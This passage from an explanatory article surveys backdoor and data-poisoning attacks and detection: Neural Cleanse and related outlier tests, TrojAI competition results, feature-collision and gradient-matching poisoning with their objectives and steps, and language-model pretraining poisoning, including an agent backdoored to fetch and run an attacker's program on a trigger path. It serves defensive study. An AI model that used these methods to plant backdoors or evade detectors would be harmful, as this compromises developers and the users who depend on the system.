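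A backdoor with one target class can affect at most K − 1 pairs, so they leave the K − 1 highest scores out of the fit. When they included every score, the backdoor distorted the curve, and the method detected 44 to 52% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models. With the highest scores left out, it detected at least 92% and raised no false alarms on 25 clean models.

An earlier method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small patch for each class that makes the model classify images from all the other classes as that class. It then checks whether one class's patch is much smaller than the median. This worked well when the attacker had used all nine other classes as sources. When the attacker had used only automobiles as the source, with trucks as the target, four versions of Neural Cleanse detected between 16% and 64% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged between 4% and 28% of the clean ones.

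### More comparisons, at a higher price

Both methods are outlier tests. They can detect an unusual result only by comparing it with results that are probably clean, and the number of clean results available for comparison depends on K.

| | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean classes for comparison (Neural Cleanse) | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Pairs used to fit the curve (Xiang and colleagues) | 1 | 81 | 9,801 | 998,001 |
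| Estimated time to search all pairs | 16 seconds | 12 minutes | 21 hours | 90 days |

Neural Cleanse can't work with two classes. It raises an alarm only if a patch's size is more than two units from the median, where one unit is the typical distance from the median. The median of two numbers is halfway between them, so each size is always exactly one unit away, however different the two are.

More classes give the user a better sense of what is normal, but also more chances for an ordinary pair to look strange. With a thousand classes, the highest score signals an attack only if a clean pair would exceed it about once in 20 million. There are just under a million pairs, so the result depends on the fitted curve being accurate well beyond the range of the data. Xiang and colleagues also warn that a small pattern may be enough to make a model mistake one class for another very similar one,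 even if it seldom confuses them otherwise. ImageNet's dog breeds probably include many such pairs.

The times in the table are extrapolated from the 698 seconds that Xiang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor, assuming that the work per pair stays the same and the number of pairs grows as K(K − 1). ImageNet would take longer because its images and networks are larger, though a user could divide the pairs among many processors. Neural Cleanse searches only K times, but each search uses images from K − 1 classes, so in theory its total computation grows at the same rate.

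In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) avoid this growth by searching for one patch that makes the model give nearly the same answer for every image, whatever that answer is, so they don't have to try each class in turn. The user applies the patch to a varied set of images and calculates the entropy of the predicted classes, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the model assigns every image to one class, the entropy is zero.

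With this method, more classes should make it easier to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. If the trigger works on at least 99% of images, a backdoored model's entropy is at most 0.11 with ten classes and 0.18 with a thousand. A clean model that spread its answers evenly over all classes would have an entropy of 3.3 with ten classes and 10 with a thousand. Harikumar and colleagues separated 50 backdoored models from 50 clean ones without error on CIFAR-10, and did the same on German traffic signs with 43 classes. But the method assumes that the trigger works on images from every class, so it would probably miss a trigger that works only on automobiles, as Neural Cleanse often did.

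### A test for models with two classes

Many practical classifiers have only two classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", and an outlier test does not work on them. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) propose an alternative in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. For each image in a class, the user finds the smallest change that makes the model give the other answer, then applies that change to the other images in the class and counts how many also switch. The average share that switches is called the expected transferability.

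In a clean model, a change tailored to one image usually fails on another. In a backdoored model, the smallest change for many images is something close to the trigger, and this works on nearly all of them. The threshold is one half, and it comes from considering two random images at a time. If M is the probability that each image's change works on the other, and N is the probability that neither does, then

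expected transferability = ½ + ½(M − N)

For example, if the changes work both ways for 10% of pairs, one way for 30% and neither way for 60%, the result is 25%. A class scores above one half only if the pairs where the changes work both ways outnumber the pairs where they work neither way.

The user judges each class against this fixed threshold and doesn't need other classes for comparison. The method therefore also works with more than two classes, and with several backdoors in the same model, which would make an outlier test unreliable by leaving fewer clean classes to compare against. The threshold isn't guaranteed, though, because it assumes that changes fail to transfer for at least half of the pairs in a clean model. Xiang and colleagues support this assumption with experiments rather than a general proof.

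### What the TrojAI competitions found

The largest body of evidence on backdoor detection comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019. For each round of a competition, its organisers trained a set of models, often more than a hundred, planted backdoors in some and asked research teams to build software that could identify the backdoored ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), gives the results and analyses which kinds of model the better detectors got wrong. Detection accuracy here means the share of models that a detector correctly identified as clean or backdoored.

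| Round | Task | Effect of the number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (February 2021) | Classifying images | One team's detectors did worse with few classes, another's with many |
| 7 (May 2021) | Finding names in text | No noticeable effect |
| 11 (September 2022) | Classifying images | 76.2% accuracy below 15 classes, 86.9% above |
| 13 (February 2023) | Finding objects in images | 73.0% accuracy below 6 classes, 83.2% with 6 or more |

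Round 11 is the most informative for image classifiers because it covered 96 detectors from six teams, and the organisers balanced the other properties of the models more carefully than in round 4. Round 13's results agree with round 11's, but it tested a different task, object detection, and most of the detectors came from one team. Reese and colleagues attribute the conflict in round 4 to the two teams' methods rather than to the models.

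The reported link between fewer classes and worse detection is a correlation, and it could have several causes. One possible cause is that outlier tests need clean classes for comparison, but this can't be the whole explanation because many TrojAI detectors looked for unusual statistics in the model's parameters instead of searching for triggers. The models' own accuracy may also matter. In rounds 11 and 13, detectors did worse on models that performed better on their ordinary task, and a model with fewer classes usually has an easier task. Separating the two effects would require comparing models with different numbers of classes but the same accuracy.

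The results also provide little evidence about models with a thousand classes. The difference in round 11 is between models with fewer than 15 classes and models with more, which is no evidence that detection keeps improving from 100 classes to 1,000.

### Flipped labels without a trigger

TrojAI's poisoned models had triggers, so its findings don't carry over directly to plain label flipping. A model trained on airplanes relabelled as birds mistakes ordinary photographs of airplanes for birds, without a trigger. Neural Cleanse and the entropy method look for a patch that works on images of every class, and there is no reason to expect flipping one class's labels to create one.

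The search over pairs might reveal a sign of the attack. If the model already classifies 80% of airplanes as birds, no added pattern is needed to cause that error, so the search returns a pattern of size zero for that pair. But Xiang and colleagues' 2020 method has an optional correction for pairs of classes that a model confuses without any trigger. It estimates how large a pattern would have produced the existing confusion and adds that to the measured size, so that similar classes don't cause false alarms. If flipped labels had caused the model to classify half of all airplanes as birds, the correction would apply as though the two classes were naturally similar, and it might hide the attack.

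A user who suspects flipped labels can check much faster by running the model on the clean, labelled images of every class that the search already requires. Xiang and colleagues used 100 images per class, and it takes a few seconds to count how many of the 100 airplane images the model classifies as birds.

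## Attacks aimed at less than a whole class

An attack that makes a model misclassify one particular image causes at most one extra error on the test set. A backdoor causes none unless the test images contain the trigger. A developer who checks only overall accuracy can therefore miss either attack as easily with ten classes as with a thousand, and one who also checks each class's recall will usually still miss it.

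### One image out of thousands

The 1/K ceiling comes from a whole class's share of the test set. A single image's share is 1/n, where n is the number of test images, so the number of classes doesn't matter when an attack targets one image.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of overall accuracy from one image | 0.01 points | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |
| Loss of recall in that image's class | 0.1 points | 1 point | 2 points |
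| Smallest visible loss of recall | 1.8 points | 13 points | 16 points |

Usually even this small loss doesn't show up in testing, because the attacker's image isn't in the test set. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies luggage. The attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe, and the developer has no photograph of that bag to test it with.

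### How to poison a single prediction

The simplest method is to add the chosen image to the training data with the wrong label, but a person checking the labels could spot the mistake. Researchers have therefore looked for attacks in which every training image has a correct label.

Shafahi and colleagues used a method called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image x that minimises

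‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them. The result looks like a dog, so an honest labeller calls it one. When the developer retrains the last layer, the layer learns to treat those fish-like features as a dog's, and usually does the same with the real fish.

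In a test with dogs and fish from ImageNet, adding one poisoned training image made the model misclassify the attacker's chosen test image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different chosen image. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, or about two test images, one of which was the chosen image. But this was an easy case for the attacker, because the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and so could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

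The attack was much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network, because the earlier layers changed until the poisoned image had ordinary features again. They then needed about 50 poisoned images, each overlaid with a faint copy of the chosen image, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Geiping and colleagues found a method that works on networks trained from scratch. It imitates the effect of the mislabelled image without including it:

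1. Take a network trained on clean data and calculate the gradient, g, that the chosen image would produce if it had the wrong label.
2. Pick some training images that already have that label, correctly.
3. Make small changes to their pixels so that their combined gradient, G, points in nearly the same direction as g. The quantity to minimise is 1 − (g · G) / (‖g‖ ‖G‖), which is zero when the directions match exactly.
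4. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best set of images.

When the developer trains a new network, each step that fits the altered images also pushes the network towards the wrong answer on the chosen image. The attacker matches only the direction of the gradient because its size changes so much during training.

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues made networks classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, among other mistakes, by altering 0.1% of the training images. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they altered 0.05% of the images, the attack still succeeded in eight cases, but they tested only ten and trained one network for each.

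These budgets are small shares of the dataset but large shares of one class. All the altered images have the same label, and 0.1% of ImageNet is about 1,280 images, as many as an average class contains. But counting the images in each class would not reveal the attack, because the attacker adds no images and changes no labels. Looking for unusual images hardly helps either. In one CIFAR-10 test, an outlier detector removed 500 images and 248 of them were poisoned, while random guessing would have caught 200.

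Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell very little, by an average of about 0.1 points across seven versions of the attack. That is well below the 0.42 points needed to distinguish it from chance. Geiping and colleagues excluded the chosen images from this figure, so the drop of roughly ten test images was a side effect of the attack.

### How often these attacks succeed

Success rates depend heavily on which image the attacker chooses. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient matching on the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set. They tried to get each airplane misclassified as each of the nine other classes, 900 attacks in all. For each attack, they trained eight networks with 1% of the training images poisoned.

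The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to it. In 58.67% of the attacks (528), all eight networks made the planned mistake. In 17.44% (157), at most three did, a success rate below 40%.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images would resist poisoning. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most consistently, compared with 93.83% on the 50 classified correctly least consistently. Some of the least consistent images needed little poisoning, though. In a related analysis covering all ten classes, they dropped 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class because a clean network already assigned the image to that class.

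Poisoning more of the data didn't make up the difference. On ten of the most resistant images, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

The prediction method failed on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In three of four tests on that dataset, the images with the least consistent answers were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, 500 per class, which makes a network's answers erratic during training. CIFAR-100 also has 500 per class, so the method may not work there either.

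This variation doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because making the planned mistake changes a network's accuracy by only one image, or 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Unchanged accuracy is therefore no evidence that an attack worked. An attacker targeting one particular image of a bag or face can't rely on the average success rate, because that image may be one of the resistant ones.

An attacker also can't easily target many images with a single poisoned dataset. When Geiping and colleagues aimed at 16 CIFAR-10 images at once and poisoned 4% of the data, each image had only an 18% chance of being misclassified as planned. A backdoor avoids this problem, since one trigger can work on any number of new images.

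### Why backdoors leave clean accuracy intact

Most of the training images in a backdoor attack are clean, and the network still has to classify them correctly to keep its loss low. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so the network can learn to associate it with the target class without changing how it classifies those images. The attacker also wants to preserve accuracy on clean images because, as Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) point out in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a developer who sees low accuracy won't deploy the model.

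Their own attack keeps the trigger out of the training data. Much as in feature collision, they altered images of the target class so that their features resembled those of source images with a small coloured patch. The altered images had correct labels and no visible patch. After the developer retrained the network's last layer on them, adding the real patch to a source image made the network classify that image as the target class.

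In tests with two ImageNet classes, poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.3% to 98.2% and accuracy on source images with the patch from 98.7% to 43.7%.

Saha and colleagues also tried the attack on classifiers with more classes, using the same ten pairs of source and target classes.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 36.0% |
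| 1,000 | 600 | 49.2% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 59.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63.4% |

With 400 poisoned images, the attack worked about half as often on 1,000 classes as on 20. One plausible reason is that the model can assign a source image with the patch to many more wrong classes. So more classes may make this kind of backdoor harder to plant, though they don't make it easier to detect from overall accuracy.

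These attacks tie the trigger to a pair of classes, so the patch only has to work on images from one source class, which makes the attack easier. When Saha and colleagues tried to make the patch work on images from any of the 20 classes, the success rate was only 30.7%. Tying the trigger to a pair of classes also helps the backdoor evade detectors that look for a trigger that works on every class.

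If a developer counted the training images in each class, 400 extra images in an average ImageNet class would stand out. An attacker could avoid this by replacing images instead of adding them.

### Models with no fixed list of classes

A language model that writes free text doesn't sort its inputs into K classes, so there is no recall or confusion matrix to check. Developers usually test such models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. A benchmark score is an average, like overall accuracy, and a backdoor doesn't change the score if none of the questions contains the trigger.

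In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents can be enough to make a language model write gibberish when its input contains a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments.

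The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Larger datasets therefore help an attacker, because they offer more places to plant the same few documents.

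### What benchmark scores showed

Souly and colleagues ran benchmarks on a different model, Pythia-6.9B, which they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. They gave it five batches of poisoned text near the end of its training. The 995 clean batches that followed weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it.

| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 68.5% | 68.7% |
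| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 49.6% | 49.7% |

On three other benchmarks, the scores differed by at most 0.3 points. The largest change, one point on LogiQA, was smaller than the 1.5-point gap between the clean model's published score and the score Souly and colleagues got when they retested it.

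A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples. The model scored 75% on ARC Easy when 100 of the examples were poisoned and 50% when none were, so a developer choosing between the two by score would have picked the one with the backdoor. The poisoned examples may have helped by making the training data more varied. Both models did far worse than the original, which scored 95%, partly because they were less likely to answer with a single letter.

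However, the attack almost stopped working when Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English. This result left open whether a backdoor planted in web text could survive the further training that companies give a model before release.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor in an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic". Most of the effective poison was ordinary prose, such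 as a note about a software update that mentioned this behaviour as a fact.

After all the clean training, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, and the smallest on 13.1%. The poisoned models never produced it on ordinary command-line tasks. Before the clean training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, and an unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing a model on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

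This attack needed far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger instead, a single 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full amount. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs of fine-tuning an agent to make hidden tool calls. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and most attempts began to work at around 1,000. The number needed seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, so 250 isn't a general rule.

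Untargeted poisoning does affect a language model's ordinary scores. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured perplexity on clean text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. The relative increase was roughly

Δ = C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In the simplest theory, a is 2. A well-trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where a small shift in the parameters hardly matters, and the loss grows with the square of the shift. A tenth of the poison would then do only a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so the simple theory is incomplete, but an untargeted attacker who uses very little poison may still go unnoticed.
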